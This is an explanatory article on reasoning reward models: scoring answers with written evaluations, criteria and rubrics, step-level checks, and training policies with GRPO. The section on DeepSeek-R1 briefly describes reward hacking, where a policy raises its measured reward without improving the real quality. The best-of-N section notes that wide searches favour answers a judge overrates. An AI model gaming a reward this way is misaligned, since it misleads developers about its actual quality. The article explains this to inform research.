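# Reasoning reward models: judging AI answers by sub-criteria and step-by-step checks

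## What a reward model does, and why some answers are hard to check

A reward model scores another AI model's answers. Developers use the scores to train that other model, or to pick the best of several answers to the same question. The older kind, still common, outputs only a number. A reasoning reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation before giving its verdict. It may split the task into separate requirements, go through a solution step by step, or do both, and it can use more computation to reach a more accurate verdict. Much of the interest in these models comes from tasks that no program can grade, which are also the tasks where their verdicts are hardest to check.

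Answers to school arithmetic problems are easy to check. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and sixteen people share them equally, so each person eats 6. A program can compare the last number in an AI's solution with the 6 in the answer key. This takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time.

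Suppose a patient asks why she should keep taking blood-pressure tablets when she feels well. A good explanation has to be medically correct and clear enough for her to follow, and it should probably mention what to do about side effects. Two excellent explanations might not share a sentence, so we can't check one by matching it to a reference answer or running a test, and a person or a model has to judge it instead.

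An automatic checker is a program that determines, without using judgment, whether an answer is correct. It can compare the answer with an answer key, run unit tests on code, or check a formal proof. "Verifier" is a broader term for any program or model that decides whether an answer or step passes, or whether a requirement is met.

Automatic checks can fail even on answers that are easy to check. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. The answer key can also be wrong. In one sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, six people drink from 36 sodas. Three people have 3 each, two have 4 each and one has 5, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 and gets 11, so a program using that key would reject the right answer. Cobbe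 and colleagues put the share of problems with serious errors below 2%. Even when the key is right, a matching final number doesn't prove that the working is sound, since some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, class creative writing, open-ended question answering and complex tasks for AI agents as hard to check. All of these may have several valid outcomes. A learned judge can score them all, but the researchers point out that its scores remain proxies for what people wanted.

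### What the scores are for

The model that produces the answers is called the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy samples N answers to a question, and the reward model scores them all to find the best one. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled another 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier ranked first. The gain was about what they would have expected from making the policy thirty times larger.

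Best-of-N is a form of inference-time scaling, which improves results by using more computation when a model runs, without retraining it. With the smaller of their two verifiers, accuracy rose until the pool reached about 400 solutions, then began to fall. They attribute the fall to wide searches turning up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The same problem applies to any imperfect judge, because picking the highest of many scores also favors answers the judge has overrated.

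In reinforcement learning, the score changes the policy itself. Over a very large number of attempts, training makes answers that scored well more likely and answers that scored badly less likely. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) shows figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how much compute Anthropic and OpenAI use for post-training (the stage after a model's first pass over web text) and reinforcement learning. Together, these rose from 5% of the two companies' combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, though the later quarters are estimates. Automatic checkers supply part of the reward in such training, and reward models supply another part.

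### Learning a score from comparisons

A scalar reward model outputs a number with no written reasoning, and it usually learns from pairs of answers. The standard reason, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is that people's absolute scores are inconsistent, so it is better to ask them which of two outputs they prefer.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for reward models. OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which predicts words, and had the model output a single number instead. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

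To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the model gives one explanation of the blood-pressure tablets a score of 2.0 and another a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose the first explanation, this loss is 0.20 and the scores hardly move. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the scores towards each other and eventually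 reverses their order.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself and doesn't show that an answer is good enough. (The InstructGPT team shifted all scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.) The training data records which answer people preferred, not whether an answer is correct, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. For the patient's question, a model trained this way has learned what labellers liked in such explanations. That will overlap with good medicine, but we can't tell from the training data how much.

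### Training a policy on the scores

A few terms from reinforcement learning recur throughout this subject. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, reasoning and final answer together. The KL penalty is a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training. In InstructGPT's version the policy receives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

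for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answer and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, the penalty helps to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model saw in its own training. With an automatic checker that worry is smaller, and some researchers leave the penalty out, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where a rule-based verifier supplies the reward.

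The training algorithm in most of the work on reasoning reward models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the DeepSeek team introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, PPO, needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy should expect to do on a question. GRPO drops that model and scores a group of rollouts for the same question against each other. Each rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

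$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely, within a cap on how far a single update can push. Take four attempts at the cookie problem, of which one is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The rewards may equally be scores from a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and trained with a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the same formula with a reward of 1 when the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. A judge that gives every medical explanation eight out of ten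 is therefore useless for training, however fair the eight may be.

One training run can use both automatic checkers and reward models. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the DeepSeek team used programs to check boxed answers to mathematics problems and run code against test cases, while reward models scored the helpfulness and safety of general answers. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

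### Two choices that people confuse

Some reward models, called generative reward models, write a text evaluation before they score an answer. The score comes from that text, for example as a number in the last line or as the probability that the model's next word is "Yes". An ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge counts as one. A reasoning reward model is a generative reward model with further training to reason at length before its verdict. Its evaluation may include criteria, which are requirements that it judges separately. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually with weights.

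Reward models also differ in whether they score the whole solution or each step. An outcome reward model learns from labels on whole solutions and gives each solution one score. A process reward model scores each intermediate step, and the step scores are then combined into one, for example by taking the lowest or multiplying them all.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts several dozen published models along these lines and includes examples of every combination. All the examples below except InstructGPT come from it. The scalar process model in the table was trained on PRM800K, a collection of human labels on the steps of mathematics solutions. GenRM checks mathematics answers in writing, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criteria, and ThinkPRM and StepWiser write about each step before judging it.

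| | One verdict on the whole solution (outcome) | A verdict on each step (process) |
|---|---|---|
| Number only (scalar) | Takes in the answer and puts out one number. Example: InstructGPT's reward model | Puts out a number for each step, which a fixed rule then combines. Example: the model trained on PRM800K |
| Written evaluation first (generative) | Writes an evaluation, which may go through every step, then gives one verdict. Examples: GenRM, DeepSeek-GRM | Writes about each step and gives a verdict on each. Examples: ThinkPRM, StepWiser |

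The lower left cell causes the most confusion. V and colleagues define outcome verification as checking the final answer "without inspecting intermediate steps". That is accurate for a program with an answer key, but it is wrong about trained models often enough to mislead. GenRM writes out a step-by-step check of the solution, called a verification chain, and then gives a single probability that the answer is right. Liu and colleagues correctly class it as an outcome model. The 2021 verifiers also read the whole solution, though they didn't write out a check. Cobbe and colleagues had them predict success after every token, or word fragment, which eventually worked better than a single prediction after the last token. They suspected that this pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout.

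Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give direct evidence in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that outcome labels can teach a model about steps. They trained one reward model on GSM8K with labels for the final answer and another with human labels marking where each solution first went seriously wrong. The outcome-trained model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Among solutions with the right final answer, 4.4% contained a faulty step when the outcome-trained model selected the solutions, compared with 3.5% for the step-trained model and 11.4% for a plain majority vote over final answers. The annotators disagreed enough that the gap between the first two figures means little. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be peculiar to this dataset, which seems right. In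 school arithmetic a bad step usually spoils the answer, so labels on answers are nearly labels on steps, but this may not hold for medical explanations.

Lambert traces the term "outcome reward model" to that 2022 comparison and notes that people have since used it in several ways, so usage alone doesn't settle how to classify a model. The outcome model of Uesato and colleagues even gave a prediction after every step, but every prediction had the same target, which was whether the final answer was correct. A model's type is determined by the label it learns from and the verdict it is meant to give, not by what it reads before giving that verdict.

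When a reward model writes an evaluation before scoring an answer, a person can read it and see where it went wrong, and the model has room to work through the problem before committing to a score. But the verdict may still not follow from what the model wrote. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) includes a transcript in which a language model checks a solution to a problem about a girl named Sara, who is paid 4 dollars per lawn, but only for lawns after the first four. The model copies out that condition word for word, then records that the solution meets it, although the solution pays her for every lawn, and passes it as sound. Because this was an arithmetic problem, anyone with the answer key could catch the error.

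### One answer at a time, or two

Reward models also differ in how many answers they judge at once. Pointwise scoring gives each answer its own score, while pairwise scoring compares two answers to determine which is better. These terms describe how a model is used, regardless of how it was trained. A Bradley-Terry model, for example, learns from pairs of answers but is pointwise because it scores one answer at a time.

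Pointwise scores suit reinforcement learning and best-of-N because each answer needs only one evaluation. Comparing every pair takes many more, since sixteen answers make 120 pairs. PairJudge RM, a pairwise model in the survey by Liu and colleagues, runs a tournament to avoid this. Pairwise judges can also favour an answer because of its position. To make training pairs for the helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the DeepSeek team had a language model compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and averaged the results. They kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap between the answers. Their safety model was trained pointwise, on single answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

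### What the benchmarks measure

Six benchmarks come up again and again in the results for these models. Liu and colleagues describe what each one tests:

- RewardBench: whether a model prefers the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety, including cases where the difference is subtle.
- RM-Bench: whether a model notices small errors and resists being swayed by style.
- RMB: preferences over a broad range of fine-grained real-world situations, with a best-of-N test as well as pairs.
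- PPE: how useful a reward model is likely to be for training on human feedback, estimated cheaply from human preferences and from problems with checkable answers.
- JudgeBench: difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- ProcessBench: whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution.

Random guessing between two answers gets 50%, so that is the baseline for results on pairs. Liu and colleagues caution that accuracy on such tests may not reflect how well a reward model does in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. A high score on RewardBench is some evidence that a model can tell better answers from worse ones, but weaker evidence that a policy trained against that model will improve.

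### From school arithmetic to reasoning judges

The 2021 verifiers brought OpenAI's largest model of the time to about 55% accuracy on GSM8K. A year later, Uesato and colleagues reduced the error rate to 12.7%. The test now leaves little room for improvement. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, three open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters average 96.9% by a majority vote over four attempts, without a reward model. The early GSM8K results are therefore weak evidence of how well judges work on hard problems now.

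After InstructGPT, also published in 2022, scalar models trained on preferences became the normal way to reward general answers. For mathematics, researchers moved towards judging individual steps. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps for PRM800K in 2023, and several groups replaced the human labellers with automatic estimates the following year. Generative verifiers such as GenRM, which write out their checks, came next.

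In January 2025 the DeepSeek team released DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output, which gave anyone a base model that already reasoned at length. ThinkPRM, which judges steps, and the Reward Reasoning Model, which judges whole answers, followed within months, and both start from those smaller models. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, from the same year, have the judge write its own criteria before it looks for faults.

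## How a reward model writes its own criteria and judges by them

In DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, the same model writes the criteria and judges the answers by them in one continuous text. The model can fail at either step, and doing one well doesn't make up for failing at the other. Its criteria may leave out something the user needed, or it may be unable to tell whether a piece of code is correct.

### From question to score in DeepSeek-GRM

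Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM on Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek-GRM's input consists of the question, every answer to be scored, and a fixed prompt. The prompt lists four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and describes what earns 9 or 10 points under each, what earns 6 to 8, and so on. The model then writes more specific criteria for the question, with weights, and analyzes the answers. Finally, it gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, in a box where a program can find it.

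Call the question $x$, the answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and the criteria $p_1,\dots,p_m$. The model first generates the criteria, then a written critique $C$ that uses them, and a program extracts the scores $S_i$ from the critique:

$$\{p_j\}_{j=1}^m \sim p_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n\big)$$

$$C \sim r_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n,\{p_j\}_{j=1}^m\big), \qquad \{S_i\}_{i=1}^n = f_{\text{extract}}(C)$$

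Here $p_\theta$ and $r_\theta$ are the same network. The symbol $\sim$ means that the text on its left is a random sample from the model. A second run may therefore produce different criteria and scores, which makes it possible to vote over many judgments.

The answers appear in the first formula as well as the second, so the model reads them before it writes its criteria. It also reads them together, so an answer's score can depend on which other answers are in the input, even though the scoring is pointwise. This seems to matter little in practice. On the best-of-N part of RMB, accuracy changed by half a point or less when the model saw all the answers at once instead of two at a time.

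In one published example, a student asks for a review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with explanations in analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM writes four criteria: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). It judges both answers thorough and clear but prefers the analogies in the second, and scores them 8 and 9, which agrees with the benchmark's label. A scalar model that the researchers trained from the same base scored the first answer higher. This is a single case that the researchers chose, but the criteria did reflect the student's unusual request.

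The model does not calculate its scores from the weights it assigns. In a judgment on a coding problem, it lists four weighted criteria but marks each answer under the prompt's four general headings instead, giving 8, 7, 8 and 9, and writes an overall score of 8.

### RM-R1 sorts the task first

RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers and outputs the letter of the one it judges better, with no scores. The researchers call its procedure a chain of rubrics. The model first labels the task as "Reasoning" or "Chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, coding and anything that requires domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended or factual conversation, rewriting and safety questions.

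For a reasoning task, the model first writes its own solution to the problem. It then compares both answers with that solution and judges their correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. For a chat task, it writes weighted criteria and justifies them, then compares the answers on each criterion, quoting or summarising the passages it relies on. The two procedures differ because correctness usually outweighs everything else in mathematics and code, so a list of general qualities adds little there.

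Their main example is the query "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B explains the disease briefly, describes seven symptoms and advises seeing a healthcare provider. RM-R1 labels the task as chat and writes these criteria:

- accuracy of information, 40%
- comprehensiveness, 30%
- clarity and organization, 20%
- helpfulness for the user, 10%

It justifies the first weight by citing the importance of correct medical information. Under accuracy, it writes that two of A's items, "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", are not typical of the disease. It also favors B under the other three criteria and gives B as its verdict.

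The researchers compare this with a version trained by reinforcement learning without first learning from judgments written by stronger models. That version chose relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%) as its criteria. It praised A for its wide range of symptoms and tidy list, called B's explanation possibly unnecessary, and picked A. With no criterion for accuracy, it never checked whether the symptoms were right.

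Chen, Li and colleagues count the first judgment as correct but give no medical source for it. Damage to the retina is a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease, so the objection to "vision loss" is doubtful. Answer A also lists jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet, which are real signs of the disease. B mentions neither, and RM-R1 doesn't mark B down for this under comprehensiveness. Accuracy was the right criterion, but the model applied it from memory. If it had labelled the task as reasoning, it would have written its own list of symptoms before looking for errors. The definitions allow either label for this question and for the patient's question about her blood-pressure tablets, since a medical question can be factual conversation and also require domain knowledge.

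### What the criteria contribute

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether criteria improve a judge's verdicts. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write criteria and score the answers four times for each question. They kept only the criteria that had led to the correct verdict, which they called "filtered". The test used Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with difficult conversational pairs, and IFEval, a part of PPE about following precise instructions. After training, they repeated the test with DeepSeek-GRM's criteria.

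| Judge | Criteria | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o's, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own | 78.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.0 | 58.5 |

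GPT-4o did not improve when it wrote its own criteria. Gemma, the weaker judge, gained almost five points on Chat Hard but did not improve on IFEval. Just asking a model to write criteria therefore doesn't reliably improve its verdicts.

The filtered criteria helped both models, but the filtering used the correct verdicts, which a judge in real use doesn't have. These results give a rough idea of how much a judge would gain from better criteria. They may overestimate the gain, because a criterion can pass the filter just by favouring the better answer in one particular pair. Gemma's filtered criteria also came from a stronger model, so filtering explains only part of its improvement.

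DeepSeek-GRM's unfiltered criteria helped GPT-4o slightly more than the filtered ones did. This suggests that training improved the criteria themselves, and that the improvement carries over to another judge. But the effect is small, since GPT-4o's two-point gain on Chat Hard amounts to about nine of its 456 pairs.

Removing the step in which DeepSeek-GRM generates criteria lowered its overall score from 69.9 to 67.5. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 86.0 to 82.0, and the other three scores fell by between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

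RM-R1 allows a rougher comparison, because it used the chain of rubrics only in versions built on ordinary instruction-following models. Versions built on the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models, which already reasoned at length, got a short prompt that mentions neither criteria nor task types. At 32 billion parameters, the two versions averaged almost the same over three benchmarks, 81.2 with the chain of rubrics and 81.5 without. The version with criteria did better on RMB, which covers everyday helpfulness and harmlessness (73.0 against 69.8), while the other did better on RM-Bench, which has a lot of mathematics and code (83.9 against 79.1). The two started from differently trained models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the criteria, but it fits the idea that they help most when answers are judged on more than correctness.

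### The gap between model-written and human criteria

Criteria written by people can help a judge far more than criteria it writes itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for *RubricBench* and had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. They tested each judge with no criteria, with its own criteria and with the human ones. Google's Gemini-3-Pro picked the better answer 57.3% of the time without criteria, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with the human ones. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with the model's own.

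Sampling more criteria from the same model didn't close the gap, but a few human criteria helped a lot. Another Google model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.4% with two human criteria drawn at random for each question, compared with 58.0% with a full list of its own. These judges were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the quality of the criteria the bottleneck.

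The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected for hard pairs. In many of these, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, and in some, several judge models had reasoned badly. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 44.6% on the set, which is below chance, although it does well on standard benchmarks. The study is from March 2026, and newer models may write better criteria.

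Some of the failures come from a missing criterion. One user asks for Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, another database, in "all the cases". That isn't realistic, and the human criteria require an answer to say so and state which cases it covers. The model-written list requires full coverage, so it favours an answer that falsely claims to handle everything over one that explains the limits and offers a smaller converter that works. Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria reward asking for the rate. The model's criteria cover the arithmetic, so an answer that makes up a rate of 3% wins.

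This problem is worst on safety questions. The judge DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on 31.3% of the safety pairs with its own criteria and 95.0% with the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the human criteria specifying when an AI should refuse.

In a case that Liu, Wang and colleagues present as a failure of DeepSeek-GRM, a user complains that an assistant's "real time" cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In the first answer, the assistant admits it has no live data and explains where to find prices. The second gives new prices without a source. DeepSeek-GRM credits the second answer with accurate prices, though it couldn't check them, and credits the first with a risk warning it doesn't contain. It rates the second answer stronger on criteria that carry 45% of the weight, the first stronger on 35%, and the two even on the rest. Yet it scores the first answer higher, 7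 to 5. The benchmark labels the second answer as better, so this counts as an error. By the standard of the savings question, the verdict is arguably better than the label, even though it doesn't follow from the model's analysis.

Other criteria are superficial, like the relevance and clarity criteria that misled the weaker judge in the sickle-cell example, or needlessly specific. For the database question, the model-written list requires a particular software library and coding pattern that the user never mentioned. Zhang and colleagues rated 17.9% of model-written criteria at the lowest level of necessity, compared with 10.1% of human ones. When they matched the lists from five automatic methods against the human lists, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria had no human counterpart. They call these criteria hallucinated, which seems too harsh, since annotators kept only what they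 agreed was essential and a criterion they left out might still be reasonable. The omissions are more worrying, because even the best method recovered only 54% of the human criteria.

An unnecessary criterion can look useful until someone tests it on a different answer. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives an example with a multiple-choice question about the numbers 21, 27, 29 and 33. The criterion requires an answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. Rewriting one good answer to break this criterion removed the answer's whole justification, so the answer looked worse and the criterion looked useful. A second answer gave a one-step justification, that 29 is the only number not divisible by 3. Splitting that reasoning into two steps made the answer no better, so the method rejected the criterion.

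### Criteria that follow the verdict

A judge that reads the answers before writing its criteria can also choose criteria that suit the answer it already favours. Suppose it leans towards the longer of two explanations of the blood-pressure tablets. It can give thoroughness a weight of 40%, so that the longer one wins and the evaluation still looks sensible. If it leaned towards the shorter one, it could give more weight to clarity instead.

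Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found a related problem, in which a judge's final choices improved while its verdicts on individual criteria got worse. The judge had already learned to write criteria, give a verdict on each and then choose an answer. They trained it further with a reward that depended mainly on whether its final choice was right, then compared its evaluations with reference evaluations that another model had drawn up from written human feedback. The accuracy of its final choices rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%, and its criteria drifted further from the reference criteria.

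A model helped produce the reference evaluations, so the exact figures are uncertain. The explanation is still plausible, because a reward that depends only on the final choice doesn't penalize wrong individual verdicts, which can simply repeat what the model has already decided. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 also learned from rewards for the final result alone, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues didn't measure their individual verdicts, so how far they share the problem is unknown.

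One remedy is to hide the answers from the model while it writes its criteria. In the baseline judge of *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the model reads only the prompt, outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven questions to ask of any answer. The method in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also works from the instruction alone. It drops any criterion that good answers of quite different kinds couldn't all meet, but it keeps requirements that don't separate any two answers. A requirement that both answers miss doesn't help a judge choose between them, but the user may still care about it.

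Criteria written before seeing an answer can miss faults that nobody would think to list in advance. In *CriticGen* (2026), people rated criteria for 240 question-and-answer pairs on a five-point scale. Criteria written with the answer in view scored 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, while a fixed list of nine criteria scored 3.33 and 4.03. The difference in coverage came from criteria that pointed out omissions in the particular answer. Because the fixed list was the same for every question, these results don't show whether seeing the answer works better than writing new criteria from each question alone.

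Hiding the answers doesn't fix the other failures either. The judges in *RubricBench* wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, and they still scored 22 to 28 points lower than with the human lists.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

Good criteria don't help much if the judge can't tell whether an answer meets them. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this on the part of PPE where every question has a checkable answer. DeepSeek-GRM picked the better answer 59.8% of the time. When they added the correct answer to its input, accuracy rose to 91.6%. It rose from 55.6% to 99.8% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 86.6% on programming problems. The model could compare an answer with a solution well enough, but without the solution it often couldn't tell which answer was better.

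For example, in the coding judgment where DeepSeek-GRM did not use its criterion weights, the problem defines a number sequence whose third term is 8. One program adds an extra $i$ at odd positions, so its third term is 11. The other program is correct. DeepSeek-GRM gives correct calculation the highest weight, 40%, and identifies the extra term in the first program. It then treats the correct formula in the second as if it had the same mistake, and gives both programs a score of 8. Calculating the third term would have shown which program was right.

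The team also examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark. In most of them the criteria were fine and the critique went wrong, often because the task involved counting, matching patterns or expert knowledge. This seems to contradict *RubricBench*, where the criteria are the main problem. The two studies used different questions, which probably explains part of the difference. Missing criteria are also easy to overlook when reading a finished list, because a sensible list can still lack the one item that matters. The annotators for *RubricBench* wrote their own lists first, so comparing the lists revealed omissions.

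Zhang and colleagues also found errors that good criteria didn't prevent. Even with the human lists, the best accuracy was about 85%. In one case, the list required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation.

RM-R1 partly remedies this by solving reasoning problems itself before it judges the answers. Its solution gives it something definite to compare the answers with, but this helps only when the solution is right. If the solution is wrong, an answer that makes the same mistake looks correct.

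## How separate verdicts on criteria become one reward

A developer can also fix the rubric before any judging starts. The judge then only has to decide which criteria each answer meets, using the same list for every answer to a prompt, and a program can turn those verdicts into a reward. The judge can't pick criteria that suit the answer it already favours. The developer still has to decide who writes the list and how to combine the verdicts, and both choices affect what a policy learns.

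### Who writes the rubric

Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, or nearly ten per conversation. At that rate, a training set of 20,000 prompts would need about 190,000 more, so researchers usually have a model write the rubrics for training.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o questions with reference answers and asked for 7 to 20 rubric items per question. The model labelled each item as essential (critical facts and safety checks), important (reasoning and completeness), optional (style and extra depth) or pitfall (common mistakes). The two resulting datasets, in medicine and science, have about 20,000 prompts each and average 7.5 items per prompt, close to the minimum. The team then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, with a small model, GPT-4o-mini,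 as the judge.

The best policy scored 0.319 on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The same training with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric reached 0.249, and the paper's headline improvement of 28% is the relative difference between these scores. But training with a judge that had the reference answer and no rubric reached 0.316. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the reference answer, and the rubric seems to serve mainly to pass that answer's content to the judge.

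Rubrics written without a reference answer were weaker. In a separate set of runs, o3-mini's rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 35.9% when it had a reference and 32.4% when it didn't. Of the rubrics written without a reference, GPT-4o's led to the highest score, 34.2%.

A source document can replace the reference answer. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) had a large open model write questions about roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, each question with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. During training, the judge has the source passage, but the policy must answer without it. On held-out questions, the policy's share of available points rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a version trained only to imitate sample answers.

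The same judge model scored both the training and the test, so part of that rise may reflect quirks in how this judge scores, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tested the policy on multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, which are scored without a judge, and accuracy on the hardest subset rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. That is better evidence, but it comes from one training run, and the starting accuracy is about what guessing among four options would give.

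The third approach is to train a separate model to write rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers in which one was labelled better. They gave a model both answers and the label, and had it write criteria that explained the preference. The criteria were either hard rules that the prompt states outright ("fewer than two paragraphs") or principles such as originality or focus. The same model then judged the pair by its own rubric, and the team kept only the rubrics that led it to choose the answer labelled better. They used the remaining examples to train a rubric writer, which receives only the prompt, and a judge, which receives the prompt, the rubric and two answers.

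Rubric-RM, which uses two 8-billion-parameter networks, averaged 70.1% over ten sets of comparisons. The best 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which writes its criteria while judging, got 61.7%. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of fixed rubrics, because Rubric-RM uses two networks and a newer base model, and half of the ten sets test precise instruction-following, where a list of hard rules is most useful. A fairer baseline is the untrained base model prompted to do the same two steps, which got 57.7%. Training therefore added about 12 points, and splitting the work in two added little by itself. Rubric-RM's advantage over RM-R1 was smaller when the two were used to train other models. A policy trained on Rubric-RM's preferences went from 21.6 to 23.8 on HealthBench, and one trained on RM-R1's went to 22.7.

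### The weighted sum

Let criterion $j$ have weight $w_j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise. The usual reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Good features have positive weights and pitfalls have negative ones, so $c_j=1$ for a pitfall means the answer commits it. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so an answer with every good feature and no pitfalls scores exactly 1. HealthBench works this way, with weights from −10 to +10, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). *RAR^2* (2026) gives the same formula for training.

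Take the patient who asks why she should keep taking her blood-pressure tablets. A rubric for her question might have four items:

- explains that high blood pressure does damage without symptoms (5)
- warns that her pressure will probably rise again if she stops (3)
- covers what to do about side effects (2)
- tells her she can skip the tablets on days when she feels well (−4)

One answer meets the first two criteria but commits the pitfall, so it scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. Another meets only the first criterion and scores 5/10 = 0.5.

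That order looks right here because the first answer, though fuller, would lead her to take the medicine wrongly. But if the first answer gained a sentence on side effects, its score would rise to 0.6 and overtake the second's, even though the bad advice would still be there. If the pitfall were mild, such as an unexplained abbreviation, the original order would be wrong, since the fuller answer would be more useful to her.

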